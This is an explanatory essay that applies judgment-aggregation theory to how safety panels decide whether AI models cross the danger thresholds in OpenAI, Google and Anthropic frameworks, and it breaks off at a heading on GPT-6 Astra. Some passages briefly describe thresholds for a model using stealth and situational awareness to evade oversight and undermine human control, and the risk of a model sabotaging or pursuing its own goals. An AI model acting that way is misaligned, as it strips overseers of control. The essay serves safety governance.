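# Aggregating yes-or-no verdicts on whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold

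## What a threshold panel decides and how its majorities can conflict

Several companies that build advanced AI models have published *safety frameworks*, which are policies on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. In its framework, a developer describes the capabilities that worry it, the safeguards it promises to add once a model has them, and who decides whether a model has them. A *threshold* is the written description of one such capability, and a model crosses the threshold when it has that capability. A *panel* is any group whose members each give a verdict on whether a model has crossed a threshold, such as a committee inside the company or a set of outside experts.

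When a threshold has more than one condition, a panel can decide by majority that a model meets each condition and also decide by majority that the model has not crossed the threshold. In the early 1990s, legal scholars described the same problem in courts with several judges. Philosophers and economists have since built a theory on it, called judgment aggregation.

### Why the verdict is yes or no

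OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which the company thinks AI could do severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a model that crosses a High threshold until safeguards reduce the risk enough, and it must have suitable security controls in place during development. A model that crosses a Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The framework is still in use, and OpenAI called it the foundation of its approach in a second document (2026) that links the company's practices to Californian and European law.

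Capability comes in degrees. A model might help a would-be poisoner a little or a great deal, and tests score how capable it is. But a threshold ties an action to one point on that scale, and the company either takes the action or does not. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presents High and Critical as levels that "map to specific operational commitments", so OpenAI needs a way to decide when those commitments apply. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the test results. It can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research, which only postpones the verdict. Preparation can be gradual, since OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross, but at some point the company must either release the model or withhold it.

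The verdict can affect how a developer handles a model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter rules. If Astra had lacked the capability, some of these measures would have been unnecessary, an error called a *false alarm*. The opposite error, a *missed crossing*, leaves a dangerous model without the safeguards that its developer promised.

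The members' own votes are also yes or no. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) define a judgment as either assent to a claim or dissent from it, with no degrees in between. A yes vote therefore doesn't distinguish a member who is 60 per cent sure that a model has crossed the threshold from one who is 95 per cent sure.

### Three members and two conditions

A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's help is compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, from June 2025, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level.

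That wording contains at least two claims:

- **P:** The model helps a novice meaningfully beyond what the tools of 2021 could do.
- **Q:** With the model's help, a novice could create a known biological or chemical threat.

P and Q are the *premises*, the separate conditions from which the verdict follows. The *conclusion* is the verdict that the model has or has not crossed the threshold. The *connection rule* is the logical formula that fixes which combinations of premises make the conclusion true. Here the model has crossed if and only if P and Q both hold, so this is an *AND threshold*. An *OR threshold* needs only one true premise, and a *mixed threshold* has a formula that uses both AND and OR.

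The split into P and Q is only an illustration. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reaches its finding by what the company calls "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and the framework does not provide for separate votes on the two claims. A strict reader might find a third claim in the word "enables", that the model's help makes the difference between failure and success, but two are enough to show the difficulty.

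Suppose the three members of a panel have read the same test results. Member 1 thinks the model is a real advance on the tools of 2021 and that a novice using it could succeed, so member 1 accepts both premises. Member 2 agrees that the model is a real advance but thinks a novice would still fail in the laboratory. Member 3 thinks a novice using the model could succeed, but that the model adds little because the novice could have got about as far in 2021 with a search engine and textbooks.

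| | P: meaningful help beyond 2021 tools | Q: novice could create a known threat | Conclusion: threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Panel's vote | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

The panel can turn these opinions into a verdict in two obvious ways, which give opposite results. Under *premise-based voting*, it votes on P and Q separately, then applies the connection rule. Both premises pass, so the panel concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, and the safeguards become compulsory. Under *conclusion-based voting*, the panel votes only on whether the model has crossed. That motion fails, so the safeguards stay optional.

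No member has broken the connection rule. Members 2 and 3 each reject one premise, and anyone who rejects a premise of an AND threshold should vote "not crossed". The conflict appears only in the bottom row, because the majority for P (members 1 and 2) and the majority for Q (members 1 and 3) are made up of different people, and only member 1 belongs to both. Discussion may resolve the conflict if it leads the panel to agree on P and Q, but the table could also show the opinions that remain after a long meeting.

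The same pattern can occur on larger panels. Let *a* be the number of members who accept both premises, *b* the number who accept only P, *c* the number who accept only Q and *d* the number who accept neither. P passes when *a* + *b* is more than half the panel, Q passes when *a* + *c* is more than half, and "crossed" fails when *a* is less than half. On a panel of nine with *a* = 1, *b* = 4, *c* = 4 and *d* = 0, both premises pass by 5 to 4, and "crossed" fails by 1 to 8.

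When two premises both pass, at least one panel member must accept both, because (*a* + *b*) + (*a* + *c*) is larger than the whole panel, *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, and so *a* must be larger than *d*. With three premises, all can pass even if nobody accepts all three. List and Pettit imagine three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. They will do so only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by 2 to 1, but all three workers vote against the sacrifice.

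With an AND threshold, premise-based voting may find a crossing where conclusion-based voting finds none, but never the reverse. Everyone who votes "crossed" also accepts both P and Q, so a majority for "crossed" guarantees a majority for each premise. With an OR threshold, only the opposite conflict can occur. If member 1 accepts only P, member 2 accepts only Q and member 3 accepts neither, the panel rejects each premise by 2 to 1 but votes "crossed" by 2 to 1. Replacing "and" with "or" in a threshold therefore also changes which voting method is more likely to trigger the safeguards.

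### From courts to a general theory

Kornhauser and Sager (1986) laid the groundwork in *Unpacking the Court*. They objected that legal theory treated judging as a solitary act, although the most important courts nearly always sit as groups, and they distinguished adding up preferences from adding up judgments. Three children who vote on whether to see a film or play miniature golf are expressing preferences, so none of them can be mistaken. But when three racing stewards vote on whether one jockey improperly cut off another, they are making judgments, and if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. A threshold panel also makes judgments, because whether the model has the capability doesn't depend on what the panel wants.

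Kornhauser and Sager also saw that a court of sensible judges may not rule sensibly. In their example, three judges with different theories of free speech rule on three laws. The court votes 2 to 1 each time, upholding a ban on false advertising and striking down laws on leaflets in public places and on corporate participation in referendum campaigns. These results match no single judge's theory. The court is consistent in the narrow sense that it would decide the same case the same way again, but no majority supports any one set of reasons for its rulings.

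According to Mongin (2012), in *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, the conflict between premises and conclusion does not appear in this article, though later writers often trace it there, as List (2012) does in *Judgment aggregation*. It first appears, under the name *doctrinal paradox*, in a paper that Kornhauser wrote alone in 1992, and it becomes central in Kornhauser and Sager (1993), *The One and the Many*. Their example is a suit for breach of contract. The defendant must pay if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds both, the second finds a valid contract but no breach, and the third finds a breach but no valid contract. The judges' findings match the table above, with different headings. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, set the case out again and entered the court's own result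 on liability as "Y / N".

The paradox, as the lawyers defined it, arises whenever a vote on the whole case and votes on the separate issues lead to opposite rulings. This is troubling because a vote on the case respects the decision each judge would have made alone, while votes on the issues give the court reasons that support its ruling. Mongin (2018) adds in *Judgment Aggregation* that a judge who sits alone never has this problem, because with one voter the two methods always agree. This is a difficulty for the common belief that important decisions are safer with a group.

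The conflict can also arise without a meeting. Mongin describes three judges who decide separately and a fourth who later wants to build on their work. The fourth judge has to choose whether to rely on their rulings or on their answers to the separate issues. An executive who reads three written opinions on a model, from experts who have never met, would face the same choice.

The philosopher Philip Pettit developed the wider version. *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (Pettit 2001) extends the problem beyond legal doctrine to any group that bases its judgments on reasons, and its main example is a simpler form of the workers' vote on safety. Pettit preferred the name *discursive dilemma*, "discursive" because the problem comes from reasoning from shared grounds, and "dilemma" because he saw it as a choice between two options with drawbacks rather than a strict paradox. If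 the group votes on the conclusion, it may contradict the premises it accepts. If it votes on the premises, it may adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject. Pettit also pointed out that a group can remove the contradiction by keeping the conclusion and giving up a premise. In the running example, that would mean withdrawing either P or Q. Each passed by 2 to 1, so the vote counts give no reason to withdraw one rather than the other.

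With Christian List, Pettit then turned the dilemma into mathematics. Their method starts from the *agenda*, the set of propositions, together with their negations, on which the group must take a position. A set of positions is *complete* if it settles every proposition on the agenda and *consistent* if all the positions in it can be true together. Put the connection rule on the agenda as well and let the three members vote on everything by majority. The panel then accepts four propositions:

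- P, by 2 to 1
- Q, by 2 to 1
- "the model has crossed if and only if P and Q both hold", by 3 to 0
- "the model has not crossed", by 2 to 1

The set is complete but inconsistent. Any three of the four can be true together, so someone who checks the votes one at a time will find nothing wrong. Mongin regards this as a real change in the problem. The lawyers' problem was that two procedures disagree, while List and Pettit's is that a single body of collective opinion contradicts itself, whichever propositions are premises and whichever is the conclusion. This made it possible to ask whether another voting rule would do better than majority voting, and their theorem shows that no rule can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions in every case.

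In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, even when each voter's own ranking is consistent. He described the winning propositions as an inconsistent system, and theorists now treat his cycles as a case of the same general problem as conflicting majorities on yes-or-no questions.

Numerical estimates can conflict just as yes-or-no votes can. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate an economy's output per worker, number of workers, and total output, which must equal the product of the other two. Each expert's figures multiply correctly. The median estimates are 106,000 euros per worker and 26 million workers, which gives a total of 2,756 billion euros, but the median estimate of total output is 2,900 billion. Averages fail in the same way. A threshold panel that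 replaced its votes with numerical scores could therefore still reach a total that is inconsistent with its component scores.

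## How published danger thresholds divide into separate questions

The premises P and Q came from splitting a sentence that OpenAI wrote as one. For its Critical thresholds the company did the splitting itself. Each contains two conditions with the word "OR" between them, in capitals, and a model crosses the threshold if it satisfies either one. Shortened a little, the conditions that OpenAI set are these:

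| Area | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them | Given only a high-level goal, the model devises and carries out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets |
| Biology and chemistry | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Connected to laboratory equipment, the model completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
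| AI self-improvement | The model is a superhuman research scientist | The model causes a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months |

If A stands for the first condition in a row and B for the second, the connection rule is "crossed if and only if A or B". OpenAI has promised to halt further development after a Critical crossing until it has specified safeguards that would be strong enough. If one majority of a cybersecurity panel rejected A and another rejected B, but a third voted "crossed", as OR thresholds allow, development would stop under conclusion-based voting and continue under premise-based voting.

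The High threshold for biology and chemistry was an AND threshold, while the Critical threshold for the same area is an OR threshold. A panel that always votes on the premises will therefore find a High crossing more readily, and a Critical crossing less readily, than a panel that always votes on the conclusion. It is hard to see why anyone would want this combination, which results from the wording of two neighbouring entries in a table.

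This wording dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming. OpenAI was still applying the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical cybersecurity threshold. The announcement's wording closely follows the first condition in the table. No replacement appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

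A threshold that lists abilities joined by "or" is an OR threshold only if the list is complete. A model crosses OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, "including by" automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Either ability is enough for a crossing, but "including" allows for other ways of removing the bottlenecks, so a panel that finds that the model has neither cannot yet conclude "not crossed". This threshold therefore lacks the two-way connection rule that premise-based voting needs.

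OpenAI's self-improvement threshold concerns recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI defines this capability as either of two conditions, so meeting either one is enough to cross the threshold. It labels the first a "leading indicator" and the second a "lagging indicator", which is odd because an indicator is normally a piece of evidence that can mislead.

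The conditions can be divided further. The first cybersecurity condition requires the model to find flaws, build working exploits, do so in many systems, and manage without human help. A panel that voted on each of those claims separately would have a mixed threshold, with an AND inside an OR. The framework contains no instruction on how finely to divide the conditions.

OpenAI also uses an AND rule to decide which areas get thresholds. The risk must have a plausible causal path, be measurable, severe and new compared with what existing tools allow, and cause harms that are immediate or cannot be remedied. As in the workers' vote on the safety device, every criterion could pass a vote even if no member thinks the area qualifies.

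### Google's AND thresholds

The thresholds in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are called Critical Capability Levels. The current version is 3.1, from April 2026, the newest of the four that Google DeepMind lists in *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Two of the levels concern AI research, and both are AND thresholds.

A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to speed up AI development, AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate, and the model's use caused that increase. It reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers improving AI capabilities, and can do so at roughly comparable cost.

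The natural reading of "any team" is "every team", so the automation level is a long AND with one premise per team. For each team, a majority of a panel could then find that the model could do the work, even though every member thought there was some team whose work it could not yet do.

Google treats acceleration and automation as two thresholds and recommends stricter security for automation. A panel applying them can answer "yes" to one and "no" to the other without having to combine the answers. Anthropic puts two closely similar conditions into a single threshold, so a panel has to reach one verdict covering both.

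One of Google's Tracked Capability Levels, its lower set of thresholds, is hard to divide this way. A model reaches it when it has enough situational awareness (it can find and use facts about its own deployment) and enough stealth (it can get round basic oversight) that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The threshold requires both abilities, but how much of each is enough depends on the other. For example, a model that knows a great deal about its deployment may need only a little stealth. A panel member therefore can't judge whether the stealth is sufficient without also judging the awareness, and separate votes on the two would discard this trade-off.

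### Anthropic's mixed threshold

The most intricate of these texts is the threshold for automated research in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The threshold covers any field in which very fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy or weapons, but for now Anthropic assesses only AI research. The text comes down to three premises:

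- **S:** Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.
- **D:** Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities as a whole.
- **A:** It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of this doubling.

The connection rule is "S or (D and A)". Full substitution (S) is enough by itself, but a doubling (D) counts only if AI caused it (A), because hiring or extra computing power could also have produced it.

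Anthropic defines "double the rate" as one year that brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined scale-up of 9 times. A year at double the rate then brings a scale-up of 9 × 9 = 81 times. This is a much stronger condition than a doubling of researchers' productivity, because twice the research input need not bring twice the progress. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that the phrase in version 3.0 about compressing two years of progress into one could refer to either productivity or progress, and it specified progress in version 3.1. Before the change, two members voting on D in the same meeting could have been answering different questions.

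In July Anthropic revised the threshold again. Discussion had raised a case in which AI tools speed up research dramatically while everything else slows it down, so that overall progress merely holds steady. Anthropic decided that this should not count, since the trend might simply continue and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. In its present form, D contains an AND of its own, because it requires progress to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The second requirement excludes steady progress, which could still meet the first.

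It also contains an OR, in the words "observe or expect", and Anthropic has already relied on "expect". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amendment to Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 10 November 2026, in which the company announced that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the future models and rate of progress it expected, not on anything its existing models had shown. A day earlier, in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. Only S describes what models can do, while D and A describe the pace of a whole research programme, so the usual phrase about a model "crossing" a threshold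 fits this one badly.

Anthropic then uses its verdict as a condition in other rules. The company must obtain an outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model past this threshold *and* the public version leaves out important information. It has also promised to delay development where necessary if it has such a model, or soon will, *and* has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. A disputed verdict on S, D and A would carry over into both decisions.

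### Two panels that split in opposite directions

An AND threshold allows conflict in one direction, an OR threshold in the other, and a mixed threshold in both. In an example panel, nobody accepts S. Member 1 thinks progress has doubled because of automation. Member 2 agrees that it has doubled but attributes this to extra computing power. Member 3 thinks automation has sped up progress but less than doubled it.

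| First panel | S | D | A | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Panel's vote | No, 0 to 3 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 1 to 2 |

D and A pass, so premise-based voting gives "crossed". Conclusion-based voting gives "not crossed". (If the panel voted on S and on "D and A" as a single premise, both would fail and the conflict would vanish.)

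On another panel, member 1 thinks that the models could replace the whole research staff, but that a shortage of computing power would still delay experiments, so the rate of progress has not doubled and will not. Member 2 thinks that automation has doubled the rate of progress, although people still do some research that models can't. Member 3 is not convinced that the models could replace the staff or that the rate has doubled.

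| Second panel | S | D | A | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 3 | No | No | No | No |
| Panel's vote | No, 1 to 2 | No, 1 to 2 | No, 1 to 2 | Yes, 2 to 1 |

This time every premise fails, and premise-based voting gives "not crossed" against a majority that thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

The two conflicts have different causes, on a panel of any size. When the premise votes give "crossed" and the conclusion vote gives "not crossed", S must have failed, because everyone who accepts S votes "crossed", and a majority for S would have carried the conclusion too. D and A must therefore each have passed, but without a majority accepting both. In the reverse case, the majority for "crossed" must include people who disagree about how Anthropic crossed the threshold. If they all accepted S, S would have passed,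 and if they all accepted D and A, those two would have passed. So at least one of them accepts S without accepting both D and A, and at least one accepts D and A but rejects S.

### Premises that presuppose other premises

Member 3 of the first panel, who accepts A and rejects D, holds a perfectly ordinary opinion. The nonprofit evaluator METR has published estimates that could lead someone to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's main findings about Anthropic. Capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The first finding bears on D and the second on A. Someone who accepted METR's whole analysis but thought the true figure was nearer 1.6 would vote exactly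 as member 3 does. (Even a threefold speed-up would fall short of the fivefold one in OpenAI's self-improvement threshold.)

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR noted that much of the confidential material it saw had several plausible interpretations. The choice of baseline also makes D harder to answer. AP (2026) reported the finding as a doubling compared with a year earlier, METR compared the rate with a period of about a year and a half, and Anthropic's text calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The same rate of progress can be double one of these baselines and less than double another.

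But A refers to "*this* doubling". Member 3 thinks there was no doubling, so how should member 3 vote on its cause?

One possible answer is "no", because automation cannot have caused something that did not happen. Nobody can then accept A without accepting D. The first panel now rejects A by 2 to 1, so premise-based voting gives "not crossed" and the conflict disappears. Any majority for A is also a majority for D and A together, so the connection rule simplifies from "S or (D and A)" to "S or A". Anthropic's mixed threshold becomes an OR threshold, and only the second panel's kind of conflict can still occur.

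Member 3 could also refuse to answer. The vote on A would then be 1 to 1, and the panel would need a rule about abstentions to reach a verdict. Judgment aggregation theory normally assumes that each member takes a position on every proposition, but a question with a false presupposition gives an honest member good reason to abstain.

Member 3 could also answer "yes", meaning that automation explains whatever speed-up there has been. That would restore the table above, including its conflict, but member 3 would be answering a question that Anthropic did not ask. The panel's premise-based verdict therefore depends on how one member understands the word "this". If Anthropic wants D and A to be separate questions, it could word A to refer to any acceleration at all.

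The same problem can come up elsewhere. A member who denies that AI progress has accelerated cannot sensibly say whether Google's models caused the acceleration. OpenAI's fifth criterion for tracking an area refers to "its severe harms", but a member may have already decided under the third criterion that the harms are not severe.

### Test scores and judgment on the whole evidence

None of the three companies has promised to treat a threshold as a formula that turns yes-or-no answers into a verdict, as the analysis above does. OpenAI designs its tests to "indicate" when a model may have reached a threshold. In August 2026, it reported that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, citing test results "in addition to expert assessments". Google sets alert levels to warn that a model may be nearing a threshold, and these may also draw on both scores and expert opinion. For its AI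 research levels, Google may also use what it knows about its own rate of progress. It expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis", and Google DeepMind (2025) describes them as "holistic".

In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, reasoning that fixed tests may miss new risks or signal danger well before the real danger point. In February 2026, it found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its current policy has no detailed list of the tests that will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

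Anyone who accepts both premises of an AND threshold must also accept that the model has crossed it, but accepting that a model scored highly on a test doesn't require that conclusion. A panel could agree unanimously that a model had passed every test and, without inconsistency, also agree unanimously that it had not crossed the threshold, because the tests were too easy or too unlike real work. The doctrinal paradox requires a fixed connection rule, and a set of indicative scores doesn't have one.

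A panel that judges the evidence as a whole may therefore still have the problem without noticing it. Compare the first panel above with one on which member 1 accepts D and A while the other two accept none of the premises. If the panels vote only on the conclusion, both return "not crossed" by 2 to 1. Yet on the first panel one majority thinks that progress has doubled and another thinks that automation is a plausible cause, while on the second most members reject both claims. An executive deciding how urgently to prepare stronger safeguards would want to know which panel had voted. Members of the same panel may also have divided the threshold differently. After A, Anthropic's text adds a clause about the trend probably leading to still greater acceleration. One member might treat that clause as a further condition while another reads it as an explanation of the first two, and without a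 vote on the premises neither would find out.

There is still a decent case for overall judgment, because members who are free to weigh everything can allow for a badly drafted premise. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the definition twice between April and July 2026, the second time because of a case it had not provided for. A panel tied to the earlier wording might have had to announce a crossing when the drafters themselves thought there had been none.

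Companies sometimes reveal afterwards which condition they relied on. Anthropic's November filing shows that it used the "expect" half of D, and OpenAI's description of Astra matches the first half of the Critical cybersecurity threshold. These explanations give the reasons a company settled on, but not how the people who reached the verdict split on each condition.

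## What a "yes" means: true, probable or not ruled out

A panel member who accepts a premise is seldom certain of it. Usually the member has a degree of belief, such as 60 per cent, and votes yes if it reaches a certain level, the *cutoff*. Every member in the examples so far obeyed the connection rule, but a member who votes by a cutoff can break it even while reasoning correctly about the probabilities.

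### How one member can break the connection rule

In the example of OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry, suppose a member is 60 per cent sure of P (the model helps meaningfully beyond the tools of 2021) and 60 per cent sure of Q (a novice could create a known threat), and votes yes on anything more likely than not. If P and Q are independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the member's view of the other, the chance that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The member therefore votes yes on P, yes on Q and no on "crossed". One person has now given the same answers that the three-member panel gave by majority. Mongin's point that a judge who sits alone never has this problem holds only if the judge's yes-or-no answers are already consistent with one another.

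A lower cutoff doesn't prevent this inconsistency. Suppose the panel asks whether members can rule a claim out, and this member rules out only claims with less than a 5 per cent chance of being true. If the member gives each premise 20 per cent, neither is ruled out. But the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the member rules out a crossing. With an OR threshold, a member can instead answer "no" on each premise but "yes" on the crossing, as the last two rows show.

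| Member votes yes if the chance is | Threshold | First premise | Second premise | Crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | AND | 60%, yes | 60%, yes | 36%, no |
| At least 5% | AND | 20%, yes | 20%, yes | 4%, no |
| More than 50% | OR | 40%, no | 40%, no | 64%, yes |
| At least 5% | OR | 4%, no | 4%, no | 7.8%, yes |

Real premises are rarely independent. A stronger model makes both P and Q more likely, so a member who learned that P was true would probably become surer of Q. In the first row, the conflict disappears if learning P would raise the member's confidence in Q from 60 per cent to more than 83 per cent, which is a large rise. In the second row, the 5 per cent example, a rise from 20 to 25 per cent is enough, so a weaker link between P and Q would remove the conflict.

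The member's answers are also consistent with each other. Someone who gives the crossing 4 per cent is 96 per cent sure that P and Q are not both true, and has no firm view on either alone. Similarly, a detective might be unable to clear either of two suspects but be sure that they did not both do it. The problem arises when a panel records "cannot rule out" as a yes and then applies the connection rule to the yeses, because two claims can each be possible even if they can't both be true.

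### The lottery paradox

Philosophers know this problem from lotteries. Suppose that exactly one of a million tickets will win, so you are 99.9999 per cent sure that any given ticket will lose. By almost any cutoff, you then believe of each ticket that it will lose. Together those beliefs imply that no ticket will win, which you know to be false. This example is a problem for the Lockean thesis, which holds that it is rational to believe something outright if and only if it is rational to be surer of it than some cutoff just short of certainty. According to Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, the thesis looks innocent but conflicts with two principles that look equally hard to deny: that if you may believe each of two claims, you may believe both together, and that you may not believe a contradiction.

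*From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) shows that the lottery paradox and the conflict between majorities have a common source. Suppose a person thinks three possible worlds are equally likely, and each world makes a different one of three claims false and the other two true. The person is then two-thirds sure of each claim but certain that they are not all true. Accepting every claim whose probability passes a cutoff is like holding a vote on each claim among the possible worlds. Replacing the three worlds with three voters gives the workers' vote on the safety device.

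The parallel let them carry over an impossibility theorem from group voting. They asked for a method of turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs that meets four conditions:

- It works for any coherent set of probabilities.
- The resulting beliefs are consistent and complete.
- The answer on each proposition depends only on the degree of belief in that proposition.
- A person who is already certain about everything keeps those beliefs.

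No method meets all four when the propositions are logically connected in enough ways, for example when the agenda includes every combination of its members by "and", "or" and "not". An agenda with only P, Q and "P and Q" is too simple for the theorem to apply, and one method does meet all four there, which is to answer yes only to propositions that are certain and no to all others. Applied to a danger threshold, this method would in effect always return "not crossed".

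A member can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions, and two of these options matter for a panel. The first is to leave some questions unanswered. If a member accepts only claims with a chance above two-thirds, they can accept both P and Q only if the chance that both are true is above one-third. The chance of "not both" is then below two-thirds, so the member never accepts it alongside P and Q. But the member may have no verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the premises are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that the model has crossed is 49 per cent, so the member accepts neither "crossed" nor "not crossed".

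The safe cutoff also rises with the number of premises, and is *m*/(*m* + 1) for *m* premises joined by "and". If Google had twenty research teams, a member judging its automation level would need to be more than 95 per cent sure about each team. A member who was 96 per cent sure about each, and treated them as independent, would put the probability that the whole threshold had been crossed at only 44 per cent.

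The second escape is to stop judging the conclusion separately. The member settles P and Q by a probability cutoff and derives the rest from them, which is premise-based voting by one person. The answers are always consistent, but the member in the table's first row would vote "crossed" while thinking it only 36 per cent likely. In the example with three worlds, the member would accept a conclusion that has no chance of being true. Dietrich and List still regard letting one belief depend on others as the most palatable escape.

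### Panels that disagree with themselves unanimously

If a panel has three members, each 60 per cent sure of each premise, and the cutoff is one half, they accept P, accept Q and reject "crossed", each by 3 to 0. This is the doctrinal paradox without any disagreement. Discussion can't remove it by bringing the members closer together, because they already agree. A higher quota wouldn't help either, since every vote is unanimous.

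The usual theorems about voting rules assume that each member gives a consistent and complete set of answers, which members of this panel may not do. A theorem that guarantees consistent verdicts under some voting rule therefore doesn't guarantee them here. The impossibility results still apply, because a rule that worked for every ballot, consistent or not, would also have to work for all the consistent ones, and those results show that no rule can.

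"P and Q" can never be more probable than either premise alone, so a member who uses one cutoff throughout and votes "crossed" on an AND threshold must still accept both premises. Premise-based voting therefore remains the method more likely to produce a "crossed" verdict on AND thresholds and less likely to produce one on OR thresholds. Cutoffs create additional conflicts, but in the same direction as before.

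A panel might try to avoid this by collecting probabilities from its members and converting them into a yes or no itself. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (Wang and Kim, 2023) studies this arrangement and finds much the same obstacle. It requires the group to accept whatever follows from its accepted beliefs, decide each proposition separately, treat members equally, and respect unanimous certainty that a claim is true or false. On a sufficiently connected agenda, the only rule that meets these requirements accepts a claim only when every member is completely certain of it, which makes the rule unworkable for a threshold panel. An agenda is connected enough if it includes the connection rule itself as a proposition, as List and Pettit's does.

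### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards without a finding

If the members of a panel all put the chance that a model has crossed the threshold at 30 per cent, they will all answer no to both "Has the model crossed?" and "Can you rule out that it has?" The first answer leaves the stricter safeguards optional, but under a cautious policy the second makes them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI based two of their best-known determinations on the second question.

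Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, a set of safeguards it had not applied to any earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 says that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had passed the threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it could not "clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". The company called the safeguards precautionary and provisional.

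The evidence mostly compared Opus 4 with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly when experts tried to get dangerous help from it. Several outside testers reported that it performed differently in kind from any model they had tested. In its report on activating the safeguards, Anthropic gave this "clearly superior performance" as the reason it could not rule out the need for them. Such evidence shows that Opus 4 was closer to the threshold than Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had placed below it. It does not show how far away the threshold still was, which a vote on "crossed" would have had to settle.

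Anthropic explained that its policy at the time applied the higher standard both to a model that reached a threshold and to one that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Under that rule, failing to rule out a crossing was enough to make the safeguards compulsory. Yet Anthropic also wrote that it had not determined whether Opus 4 required them, and said that the policy *allowed* its decision. Perhaps it meant only that the model's real abilities might turn out not to need such protection. It reserved the right to relax the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

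In February 2026, Anthropic handled its AI research threshold differently. It found that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but it did not want to rely only on the subjective assessments behind that finding, so it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised such a report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. A "yes" would have required similar work, because Anthropic would have had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them.

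### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to "meets"

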